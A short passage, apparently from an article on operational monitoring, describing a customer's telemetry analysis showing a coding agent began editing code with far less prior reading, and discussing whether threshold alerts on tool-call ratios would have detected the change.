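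The strongest sign that telemetry can reveal such a decline came from a customer, Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and, according to InfoQ, found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. Claw Times, a small news site that repeats a report by The Register, says the average number of times the agent read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

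That is a large shift in the order of tool calls, and simply counting how often each tool is used could partly miss it. A threshold on this ratio, set against a fixed baseline, would probably have flagged the shift within days. But Laurenzo chose the measure after she had noticed a problem, while an operator has to choose in advance from hundreds of possible ratios. Her data also come from one group's work, and Anthropic didn't confirm all of her claims in its account.

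Monitoring did catch the earlier data source's switch from percentages to decimals, but almost any reasonable threshold would have caught a hundredfold shift in a quantity already in the logs.
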